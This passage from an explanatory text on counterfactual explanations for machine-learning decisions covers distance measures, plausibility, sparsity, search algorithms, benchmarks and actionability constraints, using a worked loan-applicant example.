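The scales matter as much as the formula. If one unit of debt were $10,000 instead of $2,000, the closest counterfactual under L1 would be to pay off $6,000 of debt, and the explanation would not mention income.

Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 with the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each feature as its scale:

MADₖ = the median of |xₖ − medianₖ| over everyone in the data

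The MAD for income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. Five applicants with incomes of 20, 30, 38, 48 and 90 have a median income of 38. The gaps are 18, 8, 0, 10 and 52, so the MAD is 10. If the highest earner made 900 instead of 90, the MAD would still be 10, while the standard deviation would grow more than tenfold. The MAD is zero whenever more than half of the people share the same value, as they might for missed payments. The formula would then divide by zero, so such features need another scale.

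Wachter and colleagues tried three distances on the network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one white student with a predicted score of −0.57, they looked for the closest data that would give the average score of 0:

| Distance | Earlier grade average (now 2.7) | Entrance exam score (now 18.3) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 without scales | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| L2 scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
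| L1 scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

All three rows describe the same student and the same network. Grade averages normally stop at about 4, so nobody could have an average of 8.4. Without scaling, one grade point counts the same as one exam point, although students' grades differ by fractions of a point and their exam scores by tens of points. Scaling fixes this, and switching from L2 to L1 cuts the number of changed features from two to one.

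Subtraction makes no sense for features such as housing or occupation, which have categories instead of amounts. The Gower distance is a common way to handle a mixture of the two. In the form that Dandl and colleagues use, it is

d = (1/p) Σ δₖ

where p is the number of features. For an amount, δₖ is the size of the change divided by the range of the feature, from the lowest value in the data to the highest. For a category, δₖ is 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Moving from renting to owning a home therefore counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest, which makes it unlikely that the closest counterfactual will change a category if an amount would do.

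The ranges depend on the most extreme people in the data. Suppose the range at the invented lender is 100 for income, 40 for debt and 60 for savings. An income rise of 12 is 0.12 of the range, a debt cut of 6 is 0.15, and a savings rise of 12 is 0.20, so income is the closest single change. Then the lender adds one very rich borrower to the data, which widens the range for savings to 600. The same savings rise is now 0.02 of the range, and the applicant's closest counterfactual switches from income to savings, although neither the applicant nor the classifier has changed.

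Dandl and colleagues also describe a variant from the What-If Tool, a program for exploring how models behave. It divides the change in a numeric feature by that feature's standard deviation. A change of category adds to the distance the probability that two people in the data share the same value for that feature, so the change counts as larger when almost everyone is in one category than when people are spread over many.

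### Features that move together

L1, L2 and the Gower distance treat features separately. In most populations, though, people with higher incomes also have more savings, so a large rise in income with no rise in savings describes a less common kind of person than a moderate rise in both. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this:

d = √( (x′ − x)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x′ − x) )

S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two features with a correlation of r, whose changes are u and v after division by their standard deviations, the formula becomes

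d² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

If r is 0, this is the square of the L2 distance. If r is positive, the middle term shortens the distance when both features rise together, and the division lengthens it when only one of them changes.

Suppose the three scales in the loan example are standard deviations, income and savings have a correlation of 0.5, and debt is uncorrelated with both. Raising income by 12 alone then has a distance of 1.39 instead of 1.2. The closest counterfactual without limits raises income by 7.9 and savings by 3.1 and cuts debt by 0.5. Compared with the L2 counterfactual, about a thousand dollars of the change moves from income to savings.

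Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) built *DACE* around this distance because they found that earlier methods often gave unrealistic advice by neglecting correlations. In practice, DACE replaces the squares with absolute values because the exact version took too much computation, according to Nguyen Thanh, Giang Thi Thu and colleagues (2025) in *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*. However, a correlation describes how features vary across people, and does not show that one person's savings will grow when that person earns more.

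### Lewis's nearest possible world

The phrase "closest possible world" comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis argued, roughly, that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Lewis starts with a supposed change and asks what would follow, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with the outcome, approval, and looks for the most similar world that contains it. Both need a standard of similarity. Wachter and colleagues do not try to settle the long philosophical debate over which standard is best. They suggest that the right distance depends on the case, including what the person can do and how easily each fact can change. They also think several nearby worlds will often be more informative than the single closest one.

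### Near points that describe nobody

Wachter and colleagues identified a second difficulty from research on image classifiers. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier assign an image to a different class, apparently because the altered image no longer resembles any real one. They concluded that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close.

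The same can happen with loans. The closest counterfactual under L1, without limits, has an income of 42, a debt of 12 and savings of 2. Perhaps no one at the lender with an income of 42 has so little saved. Suppose the most similar approved borrower in its records has an income of 36, a debt of 10 and savings of 5, for a score of 10.5. This borrower differs from the applicant in all three features and is farther away, at an L1 distance of 2.2 instead of 1.2. But the borrower is a real person, and the applicant could match all three values within a year. Plausibility and proximity are thus competing criteria for a good counterfactual.

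One way to measure plausibility is the distance from the counterfactual to the most similar people in the data, which Dandl and colleagues compute with the Gower distance. Another is the local outlier factor, or LOF, which compares how crowded the data are around a point with how crowded they are around its neighbours:

LOF(x′) = the average, over the k nearest neighbours, of (density around the neighbour / density around x′)

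A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is normal. If the neighbours typically lie one unit from each other but the counterfactual lies three units from them, its LOF is about 3, which marks it as an outlier. This measure allows for some kinds of people being rarer than others. A high earner may be far from everyone else without being unusual among high earners.

DACE combines closeness and plausibility by minimising distance + λ × LOF, where λ sets how much extra distance a one-unit gain in plausibility is worth. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the German credit data and 1.0 for the HELOC data, so whoever applies the method chooses the balance between the two aims for each dataset.

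Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that a counterfactual needs a feasible path to it as well as a plausible end point. They object to telling low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills, or telling a severely disabled applicant for life insurance to do more sport. Their central diagram shows four possible counterfactuals for one person. Two, including the closest of the four, lie in regions with almost no data. The other two lie among many similar people, but a chain of intermediate cases connects only one of them to the person's starting point. They consider that one best, even though it is farther away than the unconnected one.

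FACE measures the length of the journey instead of the gap between its ends. Each person in the data is a point, and a link joins any two points that lie close together. The length of a link is

−log(density halfway along the link) × distance between the two people

so links through empty regions count as long. The length of a route is the sum of its links, and the counterfactual is the approved person with the shortest route. Suppose one route is a single link of length 1 through a region with a density of 0.05, while another has two links of length 0.8 each through a density of 0.5. The direct route has a weighted length of 3.0 and the detour only 1.1, so FACE takes the detour.

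The method also lets people rule out end points where the classifier's confidence is low or there are few similar people. The practical reason, according to Poyiadzi and colleagues, is that classifiers tend to be less reliable where they have little data, so a person who gets a loan by moving there may be at high risk of default. An applicant can also remove links, such as those that involve a divorce.

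FACE assumes that a single person could follow a route through other people's data. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) calls this a hypothesis. A lender's records may contain people with incomes of 30, 33, 36 and 39 even if nobody has ever moved from one to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on artificial data and on images of handwritten digits, where it turned a 0 into an 8 through a series of intermediate shapes. Neither test can show whether the routes would work for borrowers.

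### Small changes and well-supported changes

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared counterfactuals that make the smallest possible change with counterfactuals that must also lie where real data occur. They call the first kind "sparse", meaning that the change is small in L1 or L2 distance, though it may still involve many features. Requiring support from the data cannot reduce the distance, because it only removes candidates. They also derive an upper limit, that the supported counterfactual is less than twice as far away. Their argument assumes a perfect model of how the data arise, and the limit is doubtful as a general rule, because the two definitions allow the nearest approved point where real data occur to be ten times as far away as the nearest approved point overall.

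One study compared three methods on the Give Me Some Credit and HELOC datasets. The first finds the nearest approved point by L2 distance, the second is the integer programming method of Ustun and colleagues, and the third, introduced in the study, uses a neural network trained to model realistic applicants. The study measured changes in percentiles, so moving from the median income to one higher than 60% of people's counts as 0.1. The third method's counterfactuals required larger changes on both datasets, measured either by the total shift across all features or by the largest single shift.

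One refused borrower from Give Me Some Credit shows what the extra cost can buy:

| Feature | Borrower | Nearest point under L2 | Ustun and colleagues' method | Supported by data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Credit utilisation | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
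| Debt ratio | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
| Credit lines | 3 | 3.03 | 3 | 3 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest point changes all eight features by tiny amounts and gives the borrower a negative number of loans. Ustun and colleagues' method changes only two features. Each new value is possible, but together they mean being a month late less often and two months late more often. This is absurd advice, and it would presumably help only if the classifier counted some late payments in the borrower's favour. The supported counterfactual changes five features and describes a recognisable kind of person, someone who pays on time, but it is much harder to achieve because it removes seven late payments from the record.

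Pawelczyk and colleagues then asked what happens if a different model makes the decision, since several models often predict repayment about equally well and a lender may switch between them. They collected linear models and random forests with similar error rates, computed counterfactuals for one model, and checked how many the others would also approve. The other models approved the supported counterfactuals more often in every comparison except the one from a random forest to linear models on the HELOC data, where they approved them slightly less often.

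This is probably because the smallest change stops at the decision boundary. If the invented lender raised its threshold from 10 to 10.4, all the L1 and L2 counterfactuals in the first table would fail, while the existing borrower with a score of 10.5 would still qualify. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the safety margin rather than from plausibility. The experiment does not separate these two effects, and a method could add a margin to the smallest change without looking at the data.

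### How many features should change?

*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) makes the best-known proposal for a fixed limit on the number of features changed. It calls a counterfactual "good" if it changes no more than two. In the paper's example, an app tells a man that he is over the alcohol limit for driving after drinking six units in one hour on an empty stomach. A good counterfactual is that he would be under the limit if he had drunk the same amount over an hour and a half. A bad one is a woman who is under the limit after drinking 6.5 units over three hours following a full meal. She differs from him in four ways, so it is hard to see which differences matter.

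Researchers often justify sparse explanations, which change few features, by the limits of working memory. Keane and Smyth instead cite experiments on how people learn categories. People learn to sort unfamiliar items more easily when the items differ in a single feature, unless they already know how the features depend on one another. This exception matters for loans, since most applicants have some idea of how income, debt and savings are connected. Keane and Smyth acknowledge that nobody had tested the argument for sparsity on counterfactual explanations, and they call for more user tests.

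They also wanted counterfactuals to come from real cases, because a real case is automatically plausible. To see whether this was compatible with changing few features, they took 20 widely used datasets and compared every case with every case from a different class. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in only one or two features. The highest share was 1.5%, in the blood alcohol data. Of the 177,000 pairs in the German credit data, 99.9% differed in more than four of the 20 features. Requiring a counterfactual to be a real case therefore almost always means changing many features.

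These figures somewhat understate how common good pairs are in practice. Keane and Smyth counted any difference between values, so incomes of $30,000 and $30,001 would not match. A case also needs only one good partner, however many bad ones it has. In a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, hardly any pairs were good, but just over 20% of the cases had a good partner when values within about 2% of each other counted as equal. With a similar tolerance, the average across the five datasets in their second experiment was about 11%, so most cases still had no good partner.

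Their method builds a counterfactual from an existing good pair, a refused case and an approved case that differ in only one or two features. For a refused applicant, it finds the pair whose refused member is most similar to the applicant. It copies the approved member's values for the features that differ and keeps the applicant's own values for everything else. If the classifier still refuses, the method tries values for the same features from other approved cases. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) describes the original pair as a template that shows which features can change and which should stay the same. Copying from the pair alone raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from 11% to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to almost 94%. The generated counterfactuals were on average 10% to 20% farther from the original case than the members of natural good pairs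 were from each other.

The drawback is that the new counterfactual is no longer a real case. It combines values from different real people, such as one person's income with another's debts and savings, and that combination may not occur in reality. Keane and Smyth expect such mixtures to be more plausible than arbitrary values, which is reasonable, but they did not test this.

A counterfactual that changes at most two features can still be unreasonable. The income rise of 12 changes only one feature, but it means a 40% raise. The advice to make more payments two months late changes only two. Sparsity makes an explanation easier to read, but it doesn't keep the changes small or ensure that they fit together. A strict limit of two would also rule out any plan of three moderate changes.

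Other researchers set looser limits or none. Nguyen Thanh and colleagues allow up to four changes. Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, put every aim into one formula:

distance + number of changed features + LOF + penalties for breaking known relationships between features

Some features are related, so that a person who gains a higher level of education must also grow older. A measure of closeness that adds distance to a penalty for each changed feature has no fixed limit on the number of changes. But it does set how much distance one more changed feature counts for, and an applicant might not agree with that rate. Dandl and colleagues describe a method that avoids setting the rate in advance. It keeps every counterfactual unless another candidate is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The user may then choose between a single large change and several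 small ones, though the list can be long.

### What people learn from close and plausible counterfactuals

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) expected people to learn more from plausible counterfactuals than from the closest ones, and tested this with a game. Participants ran a zoo for aliens and had to discover which diet made the pack grow. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves from each of five plants. After every second round, the game showed them what choices would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the other saw only combinations that occurred in the model's training data.

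The hidden rule contained an interaction. More of plant 2 helped only if the player also gave one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Changing plant 2 alone could therefore be useless, just as saving more may not help a loan applicant if the lender also requires a clean payment record.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept 74 after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or given the same answers throughout. The 40 people who saw closest counterfactuals ended up with larger packs than the 34 who saw plausible ones. The difference was significant only in the last two rounds, when it was 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations, and was not significant when averaged over the whole game. The two groups rated the explanations about equally helpful and easy to use.

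The group shown the closest counterfactuals played better but did not show a better understanding of the rule. When asked which plants mattered, both groups classified about three out of five correctly, with no significant difference between them. If anything, the plausible group did slightly better, since only that group beat random guessing at naming the relevant plants. Closest counterfactuals may have helped people improve their next choice without showing them why it worked.

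Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest counterfactuals felt more plausible to players because they were more similar to what the players had just done. This agrees with Lewis's idea of similarity and with earlier experiments, in which people judged an alternative more plausible the more it resembled what had happened. The larger differences shown to the other group may also have been harder to take in. The study did not test these explanations separately.

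The result is weak evidence against plausible counterfactuals for loans. The players did not know what aliens normally eat, so they could not recognise a realistic diet. The excluded diets were not unrealistic either, since the full data contained every possible combination of plants. Kuhl and colleagues trained the model on a small sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ, which meant a diet could count as implausible merely because the sample had missed it. A loan applicant has experience of money, and may well notice that an income of 42 with savings of 2 is an odd combination.

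## How are combinations of changes found?

With d features, there are 2^d − 1 sets of features to change. The invented lender's three features give 7 sets, and the 20 features of the German credit data give 1,048,575. The features in each set can also change by many amounts. The refused applicant has 244 possible plans within the year's limits, counting in steps of a thousand dollars, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Twenty features with ten possible values each give 10^20 combinations, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 3,000 years. Any practical method therefore has to skip most of the possibilities, and methods differ in what they may miss.

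### Easy and hard classifiers

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the fewest changes that reverse a decision when every feature is yes-or-no. It is easy when the score is a weighted sum. A program ranks the features by how many points each change would add, then makes the changes in that order until the score reaches the threshold. This finds the fewest changes because if the top two are not enough, no other two will be. For the loan applicant, whose largest possible changes are worth 4, 3 and 3 points, the program would stop after two.

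The fewest changes needed for an approval are also easy to find in a single decision tree. The program starts at the leaves, which hold the tree's decisions, and works back towards the root. At each branching point, it records the fewest changes that lead to an approval below it.

Finding the fewest feature changes that alter a neural network's decision is an NP-complete problem. No known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists think none exists, because it would also give fast solutions to many other famously hard problems. The proof uses a puzzle about placing guards in as few towns as possible so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. One can build a neural network that approves an applicant only if at least one feature has changed in every pair on a list. Finding the fewest changes that lead to approval then amounts to solving the puzzle, with features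 as towns and pairs as roads.

Combining simple models can make counterfactuals hard to find. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) notes that one tree rarely has more than several hundred leaves, so searching it is quick, but the same search over a forest is NP-hard. A change that moves one tree to the desired prediction may move another away from it. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and list the problem as NP-complete even for a combination of several weighted sums with thresholds.

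The difficulty of finding the closest counterfactual can depend as much on the choice of distance as on the classifier. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that give each applicant the majority decision among the k most similar past cases. For a fixed k, finding the closest counterfactual is feasible under L2 but NP-complete under L1, the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend for its short explanations.

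Even approximately best combinations can be hard to find. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney prove that for neural networks, sums of trees and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no features, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within an exponentially large factor of the best one, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Their measure adds the size of the change to a penalty for missing the target score. If size means the number of changed features, it can't exceed the total number of features, so an exponentially bad result must have missed the target. In these worst cases, it is hard to find any combination that reaches the target.

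A lender is rarely in that position, because its records contain approved applicants, each with a combination of features that works. Nearly all the proofs also assume yes-or-no features, so they have limited relevance to amounts such as income. Worst cases may also be rare. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved hardness results but still computed explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one, which is what most existing methods do.

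### Gradient descent

Wachter and colleagues turn the search into a single formula. They look for the data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the new score, y′ is the target score and d(x, x′) is the distance from the applicant's own data. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises change. The number λ sets the balance between them. The program begins with a small λ, finds the best x′, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

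For the loan applicant, without the one-year limits and with the L1 distance and scales used earlier, the best x′ changes only income and leaves the score 0.1/λ short of the target:

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 (no change) | 4 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 9 |
| 1 | 41.8 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 41.98 | 9.99 |

The score approaches 10 but never reaches it. In practice, the target has to be slightly above the threshold, or an applicant who follows the advice will still be narrowly refused.

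The program uses gradient descent to find the best x′ for a given λ. It calculates how much a tiny change in each feature would change the total, moves all the features a small step in the direction that lowers the total fastest, and repeats. Because all the features move at once, the program never has to list the possible sets.

This method is not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, or any counterfactual at all. When the decision boundary is curved, the descent can stop at a point that no small step improves, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. Failure from every starting point does not prove that the refusal is a fixed prediction. The method also needs the slope of the score, which usually requires access to the model's internals. It does not suit decision trees, because their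 scores change in steps and are flat in between.

### Integer programming

For weighted sums, Ustun and colleagues get an exact answer. They first list the permitted changes for each feature, such as income up by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The change aⱼₖ is the kth on the list for feature j, and cⱼₖ is its cost. Each has a switch vⱼₖ, which is 1 if the plan includes that change and 0 if not. Another switch, uⱼ, is 1 if feature j stays as it is. The integer program is then:

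minimise Σⱼ Σₖ cⱼₖvⱼₖ

subject to

- Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ ≥ the shortfall in points
- aⱼ = Σₖ aⱼₖvⱼₖ for each feature j
- uⱼ + Σₖ vⱼₖ = 1 for each feature j
- every uⱼ and vⱼₖ is 0 or 1

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the score. The first condition requires the changes to result in approval, which for the loan applicant means 0.5 × (change in income) − (change in debt) + 0.5 × (change in savings) ≥ 6. The second uses the switches to set the size of each change. The third allows at most one entry from each list.

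General-purpose solvers handle such programs without trying every setting of the switches. A solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the cost of any real plan. It then fixes switches step by step and abandons any line of search whose lowest possible cost is above that of a plan it has already found. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The result is either the lowest-cost permitted plan or a proof that no permitted plan exists. The method needs the model's weights and works only for linear classifiers. One could replace a more complex model with a linear approximation around the applicant, but then the proof no longer holds for the real model.

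To build a flipset, the program runs repeatedly. After each solution, Ustun and colleagues add a condition that rules out changing exactly the same set of features again. With the L1 distance as the cost, the loan applicant would get the following list:

| Round | Cheapest remaining plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income +6, savings +6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Income +6, debt −1, savings +4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | Income +6, debt −3 | 2.1 |
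| 4 | Savings +6, debt −3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | None | – |

The fifth round is empty, which confirms that no single change is enough. The plan with three changes comes second because it costs only slightly more than the first plan, and all three changes are necessary at these amounts.

Some rows of a flipset may be of little use. In a flipset that Ustun and colleagues computed from credit card data, the person could get credit by raising a recent payment from $0 to $790. Another row combined a payment of $775 with one fewer month of low spending, so the second change lowered the required payment by only $15. A third combined a payment of $515 with one more month at a zero balance, which seems more worthwhile.

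### Evolutionary search

MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), the method mentioned earlier, pursues four aims without weighing them against one another in advance: reaching the desired prediction, staying close to the applicant's original values, changing few features, and resembling real people in the data. It searches by imitating evolution, and Dandl and colleagues describe the steps as follows.

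1. Create a first generation of candidates with random values from the range seen in the data, then reset some features to the applicant's own values.
2. Combine pairs of candidates and alter some of their features at random.
3. Reset some features again, so that the number of changes stays low.
4. Rank the candidates, placing those that no other candidate beats on every aim first, and favour candidates that differ from the rest.
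5. Keep the best and return to step 2, until a set number of generations has passed or the results stop improving.

One variant of the first step is more likely to change features whose what-if curves vary a lot. This would work poorly for the applicant at the second lender described earlier, whose what-if curves are both flat, because the search would find the pair of changes only by chance.

MOC needs only the model's predictions and some data, so it works with any classifier. It doesn't guarantee that its results are the best, or even that they all lead to approval. The ranking would keep a candidate identical to the applicant, because no candidate can be closer and reaching the desired prediction is only one of the four aims. Users can penalise candidates that miss the desired prediction by more than a chosen amount.

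Giving the search more aims tends to lengthen the list of changes. *CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021) uses a similar search and gives the example of a divorced saleswoman whom a model places in the lower income class. When the search aimed only to stay close to her original data and change few features, a capital gain of $7,688 was enough to change the prediction. When the result also had to resemble real cases, the search made her a married manager and a "husband" but left her sex as female. When the features also had to be consistent with each other, it changed her sex to male, which made the result coherent but useless to her.

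### Starting from an approved case

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) presents a method intended to be fast and to always return an explanation. One of its examples is Belgian customs, which handles about 9.5 declarations a second and uses models to choose which to inspect. An officer who gets no explanation for a flagged declaration may wrongly conclude that the model is unsure.

Their method, NICE, begins with the most similar real case that belongs to the other class and that the model classifies correctly. It then copies values from this neighbour one at a time. Suppose the loan applicant's neighbour is the approved borrower from the previous section, with an income of 36, a debt of 10 and savings of 5, and that NICE picks whichever copied value raises the score most:

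| Step | Copied so far | Score | Best next value to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 4 | Income (+3) |
| 1 | Income | 7 | Debt (+2) |
| 2 | Income, debt | 9 | Savings (+1.5) |
| 3 | Income, debt, savings | 10.5 | None needed |

In this example, the search copies every value and ends at the neighbour itself. NICE is guaranteed to find a counterfactual because copying every value always produces a real approved case. However, the applicant could have been approved with only two changes. NICE misses this option because it uses only the neighbour's values, and the neighbour's savings of 5 are too low for two changes to be enough. The guarantee also fails if some values can't be copied. For example, an applicant cannot copy a neighbour's age, and copying the remaining values may not be enough for approval.

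NICE needs the model's predictions and a set of real cases, but no access to the model's internals. Three further versions of the basic method select the next value to favor sparsity, proximity or plausibility. In tests on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible counterfactuals were generally less sparse or less close to the original input.

### Removing unnecessary changes

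Gradient descent in particular often produces dense counterfactuals, which change nearly every feature. The usual remedy is pruning, in which the program restores one feature at a time to the applicant's own value and reruns the classifier. If the result is no longer "approve", the program puts the change back. Pruning ends when restoring any one of the features still changed would lose the approval.

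The result depends on the order in which the program restores features to their original values. Suppose that, without the one-year limits, a dense counterfactual raises income by 12, cuts debt by 3 and raises savings by 6. These changes are worth 6, 3 and 3 points, and the applicant needs 6. If the program restores debt and savings first, only the income change remains. If it restores income first, the other two changes add up to exactly 6 points, so it can't undo either of them. The second result is irreducible but has twice as many changes as necessary.

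In a weighted sum, undoing the least valuable changes first avoids this. When features interact, no ranking of individual effects is reliable, and pruning may not even give an irreducible set. For example, a lender might require an income of 40, demand a guarantor for large loans, and refuse guarantors for small ones. Someone with an income of 30 asks for a small loan without a guarantor. A dense counterfactual has this person earn 40, borrow more and find a guarantor. Undoing any one of these changes leads to a refusal, so pruning stops at once. But undoing both the larger loan and the guarantor would leave only the higher income, which is enough for approval.

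One-at-a-time pruning works when adding further changes can never turn an approval back into a refusal. It also works for sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that fix the decision whatever the other features are, because adding facts to such a set likewise leaves it sufficient. But the result may still not be the smallest possible set. In their paper on nearest neighbours, Barceló and colleagues give an example with three features in which the first two form a sufficient reason from which neither can be removed, while the third is sufficient by itself.

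Pruning also keeps the original sizes of the remaining changes and cannot add a feature that the dense counterfactual did not change. A program can instead test small sets of features first. With 20 features there are only 1,350 sets of one, two or three, so the program can try them all if it has a replacement value for each feature. If none of them works, the applicant needs to change at least four features, given those values.

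### Producing several different combinations

A single counterfactual may involve the one change that an applicant can't make. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the different solutions that their random starts produce, but the starts may all lead to the same place. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, instead looks for k counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing from one another. It minimises

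average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × det(K)

where the average miss measures how far the predictions fall short of the desired class, and K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals:

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between counterfactuals i and j)

The determinant det(K) summarizes the table as a single number. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical (s = 1). For the loan applicant, "income +6, debt −3" and "income +6, debt −4" are 0.5 apart under L1, which gives a similarity of 0.67 and a determinant of 0.56. Replacing the second with "income +6, savings +6" raises the distance to 2.7 and the determinant to 0.93. With more than two counterfactuals, the determinant is still 0 if any two are identical, however different the others are.

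The diversity term, though, measures how much the plans' values differ, so two plans that both change income and debt can score well if the amounts are far apart. Ustun and colleagues' repeated integer program never returns the same set of features twice, which is probably closer to what an applicant means by another option. DiCE uses gradient descent, so it has the same lack of guarantees, and it then prunes the amounts one feature at a time.

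### How the methods compare in tests

*Recourse Bench* (2026), by Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, is the largest comparison so far. It covers 27 methods and follows CARLA, a smaller benchmark from 2021. It uses four kinds of model and four datasets, which cover income, criminal reoffending (COMPAS), house prices and credit default. For each compatible combination of method, dataset and model, Ahmed and colleagues drew up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction. They measured how often the method succeeded, how many features it changed, how far it moved the inputs (L2 distance), how far the results were from the nearest real cases, and how long the method took in total on a laptop.

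The table gives results for a neural network on the credit data. The features take up 20 columns because each categorical feature needs several. The benchmark counts how many columns change.

| Method | Approach | Success | Columns changed | L2 distance | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Gradient descent | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 |
| DiCE | Gradient descent with diversity | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 |
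| ROAR | Gradient descent with allowance for model changes | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 61 |
| FACE | Routes through real cases | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| CFVAE | Neural network trained to generate counterfactuals | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.7 |
| EMC-COLS | Repeated random alterations | 100% | 2.9 | 0.52 | 116 |
| CEMSP | Logical constraints | 100% | 2.2 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| CoGS | Search for few changes | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 1.5 |

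No method is best on every measure. Wachter and colleagues' method makes the smallest changes in this table, but it alters about eight columns and fails for three people in ten. The distances cover only the successes, which makes a method that fails on difficult cases look better than it is. DiCE takes 349 seconds in total, or about 7 seconds per person.

For the linear credit model, CoGS succeeded for everyone by changing a single column, whereas Wachter and colleagues' method changed 7.7 columns on average and DiCE changed 7.2. None of these people needed a combination of changes, at least when only sex and age group were fixed and there were no limits on time or money. A long list of changes can therefore come from the search method as well as from the distance formula.

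Finding counterfactuals for forests of trees was as difficult in practice as the theory suggests. Feature Tweak, which follows the paths to approval in each tree, always found a counterfactual and changed only 2.8 columns on average on the credit data, but it took more than 11 hours to find them for at most 50 people.

A separate test on the German credit data compared four methods, each generating up to five counterfactuals per person. With a linear model, DiCE's counterfactuals were all valid and different from one another, but on average they were farther from the person's original data than EMC-COLS's (1.02 compared with 0.81), and they were slightly less spread out (0.79 compared with 0.87). DiCE also took more than three times as long. With a neural network, DiCE's counterfactuals were more spread out than EMC-COLS's (1.07 compared with 0.88).

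Small differences in these figures probably mean little. Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS tests with four random samples and report only minor variation, but CFVAE's success rate with the neural network is 38% in the main results and averages 77% over the four samples. When they tried to reproduce the original papers' figures, 57 of 58 came within 15% of the published values for one method, but only 57 of 132 did for another. The benchmark leaves out NICE, MOC and Ustun and colleagues' integer program, so it doesn't measure how much an exact search gains over the faster alternatives.

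## What makes a counterfactual actionable?

A counterfactual is actionable if the person who receives it can carry it out. Some limits on what people can change are the same for every applicant, while others depend on an applicant's job, health, family and savings. A search method can only respect the limits it is given, and the tests in *Recourse Bench* set very few. Applicants also can't directly set a feature to the value in a counterfactual, such as an income of 36, and have to find actions that would lead to it.

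### Limits that hold for everyone

People state such limits in words, and Cheon and colleagues show how to translate them into the checkable conditions that a search needs. In the table, x is a feature's present value and v is the change in it. Named quantities are values after the change.

| Kind of limit | Lending example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Applicants cannot change their age | v = 0 |
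| One-way feature | A record of a recent payment can go from no to yes, but not back | v ≥ 0 |
| Whole numbers | Late payments come in whole numbers, up to 12 | x + v is one of 0, 1, 2, …, 12 |
| Valid category | A person owns a home, rents one or has another arrangement | own + rent + other = 1, each being 0 or 1 |
| Logical link | Only a person with a savings account can have a balance in it | balance ≤ 10^12 × account |

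In the last row, "account" is 1 for a person with a savings account and 0 for anyone else. Without an account, the right-hand side is 0, so the balance must be 0. With an account, the limit is a trillion dollars, which is too high to restrict anyone.

The last two rows require some features to change together. Switching from renting to owning turns one column off and another on, and a method that changed only one would describe a person who does both or neither. Someone with no savings account has to open one before the balance can rise. Each of these counterfactuals changes two inputs to the classifier, but the applicant would probably consider it one change.

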